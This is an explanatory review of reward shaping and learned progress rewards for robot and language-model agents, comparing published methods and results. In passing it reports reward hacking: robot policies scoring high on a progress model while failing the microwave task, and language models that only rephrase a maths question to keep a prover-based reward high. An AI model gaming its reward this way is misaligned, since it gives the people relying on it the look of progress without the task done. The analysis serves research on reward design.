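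Rewarding the gain in true value from one state to the next reduces the horizon to 1. On the same grid, agents with this reward came within a few hundred steps of the best route after 2 million actions. Agents without shaping needed about 19 million actions before they reached the goal in under 5,000 steps. Multiplying the shaping reward by 2 or 10 sped up learning further. In this experiment, the Q-values started at random numbers between −75 and 75, and a larger reward corrected the resulting errors sooner.

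### When shaping provably saves samples

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that a rough estimate of each state's value can reduce the number of episodes a learner needs. They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. The designer supplies an approximate value Ṽ(s) for every state and a factor β large enough that the true optimal value never exceeds βṼ(s). Their version scales the bonus by Ṽ and caps every state's estimated value at βṼ(s).

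Capping each state's value at βṼ lets the learner ignore whole regions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.9, and another action leads to a region whose entrance has Ṽ = 0.5. If β = 1.5, entering that region is worth at most 0.75, so the learner soon stops exploring it, along with every state it can reach only through that entrance. If β = 1.9, the cap is 0.95, which is above 0.9, so the learner can't rule the region out.

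Gupta and colleagues measure *regret*, the total shortfall from the optimal return over all episodes. With A actions and T episodes, the main term of their bound grows with √(SAT), where S is the number of states that the cap can't rule out. The bound on the average shortfall per episode shrinks as √(SA/T). If shaping rules out half the states, the learner needs about half as many episodes for the same bound on average shortfall.

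The benefit of shaping depends on how much of the environment is irrelevant. It helped a lot in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one side is useless, but less in a single corridor, where there is nothing to rule out. The proof doesn't directly cover potential-based shaping, because Ṽ affects only the bonus and the cap and is never added to the reward.

### Noise in the measure

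Gupta and colleagues also tested inaccurate estimates by multiplying each state's true value by its own random factor. Moderate errors (β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. Errors slowed learning less in open grids than in corridors, where few routes lead to the goal and an error along one is hard to avoid.

These errors were fixed, so each state always had the same wrong value. A measure based on camera images can also fluctuate between readings, which especially affects shaping rewards because they are differences between readings. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1 over the grid's 14 steps, so each step adds 0.071, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, twice the progress from one step.

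The learner would have to try a forward move and a backward move about 8 times each before their average rewards differed by two standard errors. If a robot acts 100 times as often and moves a hundredth as far each time, it needs about 78,000 trials of each move. The designer can reduce this number by averaging several readings or by rewarding progress over longer intervals.

Random measurement errors that average to zero don't change which policy is best under potential-based shaping, but they do bias a reward for the highest progress so far, because taking the maximum favors readings that are too high. With the same noise, an agent that stands still for 200 steps collects a reward of about 0.27 on average, equivalent to almost 4 steps of real progress.

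### Ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid

Most of these results come from small grids. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at commanded speeds. Every agent received a baseline reward, mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. One group received only this reward. The second also earned ordinary shaping rewards at every step for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs, and the third instead earned potential-based rewards for changes in the same quantities. Each group had ten runs of 1,000 PPO policy updates.

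The groups trained with potential-based shaping, ordinary shaping and the baseline reward alone reached similar performance. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and finished with slightly more baseline reward, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. That group's results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for ordinary shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

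The two kinds of shaping differed more in their sensitivity to the reward weights. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, potential-based shaping was far less affected than ordinary shaping. With large ordinary shaping rewards, the agent gave up running performance to collect them. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, ordinary shaping held the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the hand-picked target, while with potential-based shaping it averaged 0.639 metres.

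This experiment is weak evidence about sparse goals because the baseline reward already gave feedback at every step, so shaping had little delay to remove. The researchers also left γ out of the potential formula because including it made learning unstable, so the strict guarantee no longer held.

### Distance rewards that trap the learner

With a sparse goal, a poor distance measure can stop learning altogether. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied agents that receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise a penalty equal to their final distance from it. In a maze, such an agent learns to end its episodes in the dead end closest to the goal.

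Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal. Each episode treats the other's final state as an *anti-goal*, a place to avoid. If d(s,g) is the distance from the final state to the goal and d(s,ḡ) the distance to the anti-goal, a failed episode earns

min(0, −d(s,g) + d(s,ḡ))

On the example grid, suppose one of the two episodes ends at (2,0), the foot of the wall. The table shows what the other would earn for ending in various cells:

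| Final cell | Distance penalty alone | With (2,0) as the anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0), the foot of the wall | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| (2,2) | −4.47 | −2.47 |
| (2,4) | −5.66 | −1.66 |
| (3,4), the gap | −5.00 | −0.88 |
| (4,4) | −4.47 | 0 |
| (6,0), the goal | 1 | 1 |

Under the distance penalty, a failed episode gets the highest reward if it ends in the dead end. The anti-goal gives the dead end the lowest reward of these cells, and the reward now rises all the way through the gap. The algorithm also leaves the episode that ended closer to the goal out of the policy update, unless it reached the goal or the two episodes ended within a set distance of each other. Once the other episode reaches the goal, the two distances in the formula are equal, so every failure gets a reward of 0. This returns the agent to the sparse reward without a schedule for fading out the shaping.

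Trott and colleagues ran each method five times. In a two-dimensional maze, the agent trained with the plain distance penalty never reached the goal, while the agent trained with Sibling Rivalry found it in all five runs. The plain penalty also failed on a 13 × 13 grid where the agent had to reproduce a pattern by switching pixels on and off. The grid had no walls, but early random switches mostly increased the distance to the pattern, so the agent learned not to switch pixels at all.

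Sibling Rivalry requires complete episodes and control over the start and goal. In mazes with very long dead ends, it worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for including the closer episode.

### Learning without shaping

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the goal instead of the reward. The policy receives the goal as an input. After a failed episode, the algorithm stores a copy of the episode with the goal replaced by a state the agent reached, which makes it a successful example of a different task. An agent that ends at (2,2) learns how to reach (2,2), and the neural network must generalise from many such examples to the real goal.

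With this method, the agent in Trott and colleagues' experiments quickly learned the pixel task, where every pattern it produced was a useful example. In the two-dimensional maze, it reached the goal in only one of five runs. The early episodes all ended far from the goal, and what the agent learned about those places didn't carry over to the goal.

Another option, used by Salimans and Chen in 2018, is to start episodes from states late in a demonstration. On the example grid, the agent would first start at (6,1), where a random move reaches the goal one time in four. Once the agent succeeds reliably from one start, the designer moves the start back by one reference point, and repeats this until the agent starts at (0,0). Each stage adds one new choice between four actions, so the agent has 56 options to try across the 14 stages, compared with 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves. The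 reward remains sparse, so the agent gets no extra reward for copying a detour in the demonstration.

This requires a way to put the agent into any recorded state, which is easy in most simulators but often impossible with a real robot. A robot can't start an episode halfway through a backflip, for example. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that never return to a starting state. They made the training environment easier instead. In a hunting task where deer run away from the agent, for example, they added some deer that walk towards it. Agents trained with such changes performed better when tested in the original environments.

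The best method depends mainly on what the designer can control and measure. If the designer has a simulator and one good demonstration, starting episodes near the goal is attractive because it needs no measure of progress. Relabelling suits tasks with many possible goals, provided the states an untrained agent reaches resemble those it must reach later. Potential-based shaping is better when the goal is fixed, the agent can't start from arbitrary states and the designer has a measure of progress that follows the real route. If only straight-line distance is available and obstacles make it misleading, Sibling Rivalry is safer than the plain distance penalty, as long as the designer can repeat episodes from the same start.

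## Learning a progress measure from demonstrations and video

A robot folding a shirt has no map on which to count the remaining steps, and the only record of success may be a video. Several recent systems therefore train a neural network to estimate progress from images. The training labels that are easiest to obtain are based on when each frame occurs in the video.

### Elapsed time as a label

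The simplest method labels the frame at step t of a successful T-step demonstration with t/T. This needs no human annotation, and a network trained on many such frames can estimate progress in new images. The method assumes that every step contributes equally to completing the task.

The 18-step reference with the detour violates this assumption. The label at (6,2), where the demonstrator turned back, is 12/18, or 0.67. Two steps later, at (4,2), it is 14/18, or 0.78, although the goal is now four steps away instead of two. An agent rewarded for increases in the label would receive a reward of 0.11 for walking away from the goal.

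Pauses in a demonstration cause a different error. Suppose the demonstrator follows the 14-step reference but waits ten steps at the corner (0,4). The corner now appears in 11 frames, with labels from 4/24 to 14/24, and a network that minimises its squared error predicts their average, 0.375. It predicts 0.125 for the cell before the corner and 0.625 for the cell after it. Entering and leaving the corner therefore earn 0.25 each, six times as much as any other step.

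Both problems occur during careful alignment. A robot may cross the table in one second and then take five to line up a plug with its socket. Time labels assign most of the task's progress to those five seconds, including every overshoot and correction. The label is also high near the end even if the plug is still beside the socket.

Choosing better demonstrations helps, but filtering out individual steps can help more. In *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used imitation learning to train a robot to insert a peg. Discarding low-quality demonstrations raised its success rate from 50% to 66.7%, while filtering out individual unhelpful steps raised it to 100%.

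### What a progress model can output

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of output. Each leaves the designer with a different task.

| Output | Example | What the designer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a state | Robometer, which estimates progress and success from video | Reward changes in the score, since rewarding the score itself can make waiting pay |
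| Change between two states | VLAC, which compares images from before and after an action | Limit the errors that build up when many changes are added |
| Ranking | RL-VLM-F, which collects preferences between pairs of images | Convert the preferences into a number |
| Program | Text2Reward, which generates reward code from a task description | Give the code access to object positions and other variables |

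Many of these systems use vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text. Some, such as TOPReward and GVL, use the model unchanged. TOPReward prompts the model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL prompts it to estimate progress from video frames. Others, including Robometer, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, train the model further on robot data. An unchanged model needs no reward labels, but the survey describes its output as a semantic prior that usually needs rescaling or thresholds before it can serve as a reward.

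According to the survey, showing that progress estimates are accurate is also separate from showing that they improve the trained policy. A policy can improve because of how it explores or how episodes start, even if the progress estimates are poor, and an accurate model can be too noisy or too slow to guide training.

Wang, Tang and colleagues found that a progress model can order images more accurately than another model yet train a less successful policy. They tested models on pairs of images that differed slightly, such as a peg just above its hole and a peg that had drifted sideways. The model trained on time labels ordered 70.0% of the pairs correctly, the best result among the seven rival methods. ViVa, which derives its estimates from a video-generation model, ordered 40.8% correctly. But when the same models guided training on flawed demonstrations of that task, the policy succeeded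 in 36.7% of trials with ViVa and 10.0% with time labels.

### TimeRewarder: time between pairs of frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, keep elapsed time as the label but apply it to pairs of frames. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the label is

d(u,v) = (v − u)/(T − 1)

The network receives two images and predicts the distance between them, which is 1 from the first frame to the last and −1 in reverse order. Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so the reversed pairs, which show the task being undone, serve as a substitute. Reversal also handles pauses in which nothing moves, because the identical images appear in both orders and their labels average to 0.

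Reinforcement learning needs the distance between neighbouring frames, which is tiny. Training therefore picks a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a 100-frame video, neighbouring frames make up about 19% of the training pairs, compared with 2% if every pair were equally likely.

The network also predicts probabilities for 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of a single number. Each label is split between the two nearest bins. Neighbouring frames in the 100-frame video are about 0.01 apart, so the network learns to put roughly 60% of the probability on the bin just above zero and 40% on the bin just below.

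The network stays fixed while the agent learns. At each step, the agent's reward is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one, plus a weighted reward for success. The predicted distance should be about 0 when the agent stands still and negative when it undoes earlier work.

Liu and colleagues justify their reward with an argument close to potential-based shaping. If the demonstrator is optimal and every step gives a reward of −1, the time remaining is exactly the negative of the state's value. But their reward leaves out γ, and because the network scores each pair separately, its predictions around a loop may not add up to 0. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't strictly hold.

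Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 videos per task and eight training runs. It reached nearly perfect success on nine of the tasks within 200,000 interactions each. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward, which has access to the true positions of objects, on nine tasks.

Removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced performance on two tasks, pushing with a stick and putting a ball in a basket, because the network then treated failed grasps as partial success. Predicting a single number instead of bins reduced performance on tasks where a long preparation leads to one brief, decisive movement.

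The 100 videos came from scripted controllers, which presumably hesitate and backtrack much less than people do. The result is therefore weak evidence about messy recordings, for which time labels are least reliable. In a further test on three tasks, combining one simulated demonstration with 20 videos of people worked substantially better than using either source alone.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles back-and-forth motion poorly. Suppose a hand passes the same point twice, once on its way to open a drawer, with four steps left, and again as it withdraws, with one step left. A network that receives single frames can't distinguish the two moments, so it estimates the average, 2.5 steps, for both. They suggest giving the network several recent frames instead.

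### RARM: one demonstration and a confidence threshold

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only one demonstration per task. Its network learns to compare five-frame clips rather than predict progress, and it is trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles.

For each clip, the network learns to give high similarity scores to other clips from the same part of the video and low scores to clips from elsewhere in the video, clips from other videos, and clips from the same part played backwards. The backward clips matter because actions such as opening and closing a drawer produce the same images in opposite orders.

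To use the network on a new task, the designer cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and labels each clip j with πⱼ, the fraction of the demonstration's time that has elapsed. During training, the algorithm compares the agent's latest clip with every reference clip and picks the one with the highest similarity score. This is nearest-point matching with a learned similarity in place of distance. It has the same flaw, because some reference clip always scores highest, even after the robot has dropped the shirt.

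The confidence threshold addresses this flaw. The algorithm first compares the demonstration with itself and records the highest score, mⱼ, that each clip receives. A match to clip j counts only if its score is at least

δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5

Suppose a distinctive folding movement reaches 3.0 in the self-comparison and a slow stretch reaches 2.0. The thresholds are then 2.5 and 1.5, so a score of 2.0 is enough for the slow stretch but not for the fold.

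If the match is confident and πⱼ exceeds the agent's highest progress so far, the agent's progress rises to πⱼ and it receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, its progress stays the same and the reward is 0.

A rise in progress earns a reward of 1, regardless of its size. In the earlier example of a reference that crosses itself, a false jump from point 20 to point 71 would earn 1 instead of 51, but it would still be permanent. The fixed reward makes the demonstrator's pace less important, but an agent that advances in many small moves earns more than one that covers the same ground in a few large ones. In the simulated tasks, a penalty of 0.5 per step and a reward of 5 for success counteract this.

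To see what the threshold does, Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. For every model, they gave a reward of 1 whenever the progress estimate exceeded its previous maximum. The table shows the failed attempt's total reward as a share of the successful attempt's.

| Model | Reward for failure ÷ reward for success |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP, which measures distance to a goal image | 0.82 |
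| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without the threshold | about 1.89 |

Without the threshold, the failed attempt received almost twice as much reward as the successful one. This compares only one pair of attempts, though, and the rival models don't normally use the rule to give rewards. A failed attempt that completes part of the fold should also receive some reward, so the ideal ratio of failed to successful reward isn't necessarily 0.

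In simulation, Yang and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on four Meta-World tasks and five longer tasks from LIBERO, a set of household tasks. RARM had the best overall success rate. In a separate test on LIBERO, agents trained with RARM succeeded in 95.6% of episodes, compared with 48.8% for Robometer, the next-best method. When the researchers pushed the arm 20 centimetres off course mid-episode, the rates fell to 48.2% and 23.7%. The LIBERO training episodes started from states within a demonstration, which makes a sparse goal easier to reach under any reward.

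The real-robot tests started with π₀, a pretrained policy that controls a robot from images and instructions. The table shows successes in 30 trials, before training and after 90 training episodes with each reward.

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
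| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM also led after 30 and 60 episodes, except that it and Robometer both had 4 successes after 30 episodes of shirt folding. RARM's advantage on the shirt appeared only once the robot had produced enough partial folds to learn from. With 30 trials, chance could easily explain the gap of 25 to 20 on the eraser task, but not the gap of 25 to 9 on the shirt.

The reference for each real task was a successful attempt by π₀ itself, so the method needed no new human demonstration even for shirt folding, where π₀ succeeded only twice in 30 trials. RARM takes less than 10 milliseconds per frame, while the vision-language models in the comparison had upper limits of 50 to 300 milliseconds. Its developers expect trouble with large changes of viewpoint, contacts too small to see, and tasks that repeat the same movement.

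*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of learning from the policy's own successes and uses no fixed reference. It encodes each attempt in a training batch with a pretrained video model, then rewards each failure by its closeness to the successes. A policy that began with one demonstration per task rose from 48.9% to 99.2% success on LIBERO in 200 training steps. Three systems rewarded only for success had already reached 96.9% to 98.0%, although they started from different policies, so the benchmark leaves little room to show what the extra reward adds.

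### Dream2Reward: scoring each movement

A score for a state can stay high after a mistake, because a robot that has just dropped a cup over a saucer still looks nearly finished. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores the latest movement instead. It encodes each image as a vector and defines a movement as the change in this vector over half a second. A network trained only on successful demonstrations uses the instruction and the preceding frames to predict the movement that would occur in a successful attempt.

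The reward compares the actual movement with the prediction. If θ is the angle between them and m is the shorter length divided by the longer, then

reward = m cos θ − 0.3(1 − m)

| Actual movement | cos θ | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right direction, half or twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 60° off, right length | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Almost none | any | about 0 | −0.30 |
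| Opposite direction, right length | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

A stalled robot therefore loses reward at every step, however close to the goal it looks. But these rewards do not telescope, so their total depends on the number of good movements rather than the distance covered. An agent that could keep making plausible movements without finishing the task would keep accumulating reward.

That did not happen in two LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Agents trained on this reward alone, with no reward for success, reached nearly full success on both tasks over five runs. Agents trained on Robo-Dopamine's reward solved neither task. On the microwave task, the 20% of their checkpoints with the highest rewards had an average success rate of 0.5%. Getting a high reward while failing the true objective is called *reward hacking*.

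The evidence that the model recognises failures on a real robot is weaker than it looks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine. The successes were 200 human demonstrations and 34 attempts by a trained policy, while all 166 failures came from the policy. A detector that could only tell human demonstrations from policy attempts, and guessed when comparing two policy attempts, would score (200 + 34/2)/234, or 93%. Comparing successes and failures by the same policy would be a fairer test.

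### DenseReward: simulating failures

TimeRewarder and Dream2Reward learn only from successes. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) deliberately produce failures in a simulator. They divide picking and placing an object into five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and disturb one of them. For example, shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on air, and rotating the gripper during the move makes it drop the object. Automatic checks discard episodes in which the disturbance did not cause the intended failure.

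If the robot drops the object, the progress label rises until the drop and then decays. If the robot hits something and recovers, the label falls and then climbs again. Together with data from other sources, these episodes gave a total of 26,579 for training and testing a vision-language model that receives the current frame and two earlier ones.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 when Fang and colleagues left out the failures. The best competing model, RoboReward, had an error of 0.230. However, the test labels came from the same dataset as the training labels, so a competing model with a different but equally sensible scale would also show large errors. On real-robot recordings, the model's error was 0.259.

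In reinforcement learning on LIBERO, Fang and colleagues reward the level of progress after every five actions, which would normally encourage stalling. They scale these rewards to total at most about 1 per episode, the same as the reward for success, so an agent can't get more reward by never finishing than by finishing. Success rates were similar to or better than with the sparse reward alone. On a real robot, adding the progress reward raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each policy had ten trials, so these gains amount to two and three extra successes.

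### Distance through a graph of demonstrations

PRIME, a method from Wang, Tang and colleagues, measures progress by distance through a graph instead of elapsed time. Each recorded moment is a node. PRIME links consecutive moments, as well as moments from different demonstrations if the robot's positions and the camera images are both close. A link's length is the distance the gripper moves, plus a small term for opening and closing. The progress measure is the shortest distance through the graph to any successful end state, and the reward is the reduction in that distance.

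This needs more than one demonstration, as the grid example shows. In the 18-step recording alone, the only known route from (6,2) to the goal is the detour, so going west looks like progress. Including the 14-step reference, which also passes through (6,2), adds the direct route south to the graph. The remaining distance is then 2 at (6,2) and 4 at (4,2), so the retreat increases it by 2. A pause leaves the distance unchanged because the gripper doesn't move.

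On a real robot, Wang, Tang and colleagues used the progress estimates to decide which parts of the demonstrations a policy should imitate most often. Each cell gives the success rate over 30 trials with flawed demonstrations, followed by the rate with expert ones.

| Task | Plain imitation | Time labels | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and place an object | 86.7%, 100% | 80.0%, 90.0% | 96.7%, 100% |
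| Insert a peg | 33.3%, 86.7% | 16.7%, 76.7% | 73.3%, 100% |
| Insert a peg, harder version | 20.0%, 66.7% | 10.0%, 33.3% | 70.0%, 100% |
| Plug in a charger | 10.0%, 46.7% | 0%, 26.7% | 50.0%, 66.7% |

In the real-robot experiments, time labels did worse than no progress measure in every case. They did help in simulated reinforcement learning, where the average success rate was 54.0% with the sparse reward, 60.8% with time labels and 67.4% with graph distance. Time labels may have helped there because the simulated agent also earned a bonus for success, which could partly correct a flawed progress measure. The difference between time labels and graph distance in simulation is about one standard deviation over three runs, so it is much less certain than the real-robot result.

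The method depends on linking the right moments. When the researchers varied how close two positions had to be for their moments to be linked, success on the harder peg task ranged from 30.0% to 70.0%. When links were based on images alone, success fell to 26.7%. The graph also requires the gripper's recorded position, so the method can't be applied directly to ordinary videos of people.

### One model in four tests

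All the results above for TimeRewarder, RARM, SRPO, Dream2Reward, DenseReward and PRIME come from their developers, and none of these papers repeats another's main experiment. The closest thing to independent evidence is on Robometer, which four of the groups compared with their own methods.

| Tested by | Measure | Robometer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Passing a container, after 90 training episodes | 5 of 30 | 14 of 30 with the success reward only |
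| Wang, Tang and colleagues | Harder peg task, expert demonstrations | 90.0% | 66.7% with plain imitation |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues | Charger, expert demonstrations | 23.3% | 46.7% with plain imitation |
| Fang and colleagues | Average error of progress estimates | 0.366 | 0.289 for a vision-language model without reward training |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | Ranking successes above failures | 93% | 50% by chance |

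Robometer's results range from near the best to worse than using no progress model, partly because the tests measure different things. Ranking successes above failures requires only the right order, while a low average error requires matching another group's scale. Wang, Tang and colleagues also trained their own version of Robometer, on the same vision-language model as the other methods they compared it with. But that group's two policy tests gave opposite results despite using the same procedure, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about the next.

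The available data is therefore a better basis for choosing a method than any published ranking. RARM needs only one clean demonstration, provided the task doesn't repeat itself, while TimeRewarder suits a large set of videos with little hesitation or backtracking. Graph distance suits imperfect robot recordings that include gripper positions. If a simulator can reproduce the likely mistakes, the designer can add failures to the training data.

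## Progress rewards for language-model agents

A language model that solves a maths problem or operates a phone also has a sparse goal. A program can check the final answer or the final state of the phone, but the model may write dozens of lines or press dozens of buttons before then. The state is the text so far, or the screen and the apps behind it, and there is no natural measure of distance between such states. For example, two half-finished proofs can share most of their words even though only one of them can be completed. Many different sequences of steps can also succeed, so departing from a reference trajectory is weak evidence of a mistake.

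The usual way to train on the outcome alone is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several attempts at the same task and gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt receives the resulting credit, so a good step in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the error that caused the failure. If every attempt fails, all the credits are 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

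### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress made by a step as the change it causes in the probability of eventual success. A second policy μ, called the *prover*, supplies the probabilities. For a step a in state s,

progress = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s)

where V^μ(s) is the prover's chance of finishing correctly from the state before the step, and Q^μ(s,a) is its chance after the step.

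Suppose the prover completes a partial solution correctly in 2 of 10 tries. The model adds a useful substitution, and the prover now succeeds in 5 of 10. The reward for this step is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If an arithmetic slip then lowers the success rate to 0.1, the reward for that step is −0.4, but the reward for the substitution is still 0.3. With only 10 tries at each point, the standard error of the first difference is about 0.2, so Setlur and colleagues train a network on many such samples to predict progress.

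These rewards are potential differences, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over a complete solution they add up to 0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.2 if it is wrong, whatever steps the model took. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that progress measured under any policy can serve as an optimal step reward, but that rewarding the chance of success directly can lead to a worse policy. The choice of prover therefore affects how quickly the model learns, but not which policy is best.

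This guarantee applies when the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards. *Rewarding Progress* instead credits each step with its own progress plus the expected outcome, leaving out later progress. Training can then favour the wrong steps if the prover's estimates of which steps are good differ greatly from the model's.

### Provers that are too strong or too weak

A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any starting point, even after a useless step or a mistake, so its chance of success stays near 1 and every step earns a reward of about 0. Steps also earn about 0 with a very weak prover, because it fails from every starting point.

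Setlur and colleagues build provers of different strengths by letting a model make K attempts and keeping a correct one, if any. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows the reward for two useful steps.

| Attempts K | Step that raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 | Step that raises q from 0.01 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
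| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.08 |

The best prover depends on how hard the problem is for the model. With K = 1, the prover is the model itself, and its progress rewards add no new information on average. This is because policy-gradient training already credits each step with the success that follows it, and subtracting the value of the previous state does not change the average update.

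In a toy task where the model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, progress rewards helped only with provers in a middle range of strength. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The trained models only rephrased the question, because the reward stayed high as long as the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

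In their main experiments in 2024, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on maths problems. Adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion model reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The weaker 2-billion prover worked best for both models. Setlur and colleagues presented this as the first significant success for step rewards from a learned model, since earlier automated step rewards had raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

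### What the estimates cost

The sixfold gain is measured in training iterations, a measure researchers have since questioned. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared step rewards with outcome rewards using the same models, problems and amount of computation. They cut each solution at five points and had the model write k continuations from each. The step reward was the change in success rate from one cut to the next.

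With k = 4, each solution needs 20 continuations. If these are half as long as a full solution on average, they use as many tokens as 10 full solutions. This fits the measured 91% of generated tokens that went to continuations. For the same number of tokens, training made 50 updates with the step reward and 584 without it.

After equal numbers of updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 1.5 percentage points more accurate when trained with the step reward (k = 4) than with outcome-only training. With equal compute, the step reward was far behind, and versions that used less compute narrowed the gap but did not close it. The table shows the difference in accuracy from outcome-only training, in percentage points over 12 runs.

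| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

Singh and colleagues also tried a simple learned predictor of success, which needs no continuations. One version finished 0.7 points ahead of the baseline at equal tokens but 0.7 behind at equal training time. Training mostly on problems with a predicted success rate near one half worked better. It gained 0.8 points on this model at equal tokens, although the baseline with a better learning-rate schedule came within half a point of that result.

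These experiments used small models and measured progress under the model being trained, so they don't test a separate prover, which Setlur and colleagues consider essential. They show that a method can be ahead when compared per update but far behind once the computation used to estimate progress is counted.

Theoretical results are also more favorable to outcome rewards than they used to be. Jia and colleagues proved that, if the data cover the relevant states and actions, learning from total rewards needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. That factor can still be large. Under one of their bounds, a task with ten times as many steps could need up to 1,000 times as many recorded attempts to reach the same accuracy.

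Step rewards worked better in some experiments. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained on grade-school maths reached 63.7% with step rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. A mixture with 10% step reward reached 49.3%, which is lower than outcome rewards alone, so differences of a few points in this experiment may not mean much. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports faster learning when a language model scores the steps, but it measures speed in training steps, which leaves out the computation needed for scoring.

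### Counting the checks that pass

Estimating success from continuations is harder for agents that act in the world, because they can't undo some actions, such as sending a message, whereas a model can restart a proof from any line. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* raises the same objection for robots. Learned step rewards are also difficult to use. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), human labels for each step are prohibitively expensive, and models trained on them often fail to transfer to new tasks.

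*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) avoids both problems by measuring progress with the program that decides whether the agent has succeeded. In one example, the user wants a wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms turned off, and the program checks each of the three changes separately. *ProCredit* runs these checks after every turn and defines progress as the fraction that pass. Each turn earns half the change in that fraction, so here the agent earns 0.167 for passing one more check and loses 0.167 for undoing it.

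An agent that only reads the list of alarms scores 0 in total. One that makes two of the three changes scores 0.33, and one that succeeds scores 1.5, including 1 for the outcome. An outcome reward alone would give both failed attempts the same score. The method needs no reference trajectory, and the agent can make the changes in any order.

The method gives each turn credit for the whole attempt's score and for the reward from that turn onwards. Reading the list earns no reward, but it receives as much credit as the first change because all the progress comes after it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, averaged over three training runs.

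| Parameters | Best outcome-only method | GRPO with final progress added to the score | *ProCredit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9 billion | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

The gain is largest for the smallest model, whose groups of attempts fail completely more often. Even this 4-point lead is uncertain, because the best outcome-only method varied by 5.6 points between runs. Adding final progress to the score without assigning it to particular turns did worse than the best outcome-only method at every size. How the algorithm distributes progress across turns therefore seems to matter more than whether it measures progress.

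Discounting hurt performance more than any other change. With γ = 0.95 instead of 1, completion fell by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three sizes. At this discount, the first turn receives 0.63 of the outcome reward in a 10-turn success and 0.23 in a 30-turn success. The models learned to stop sooner, and completion fell mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

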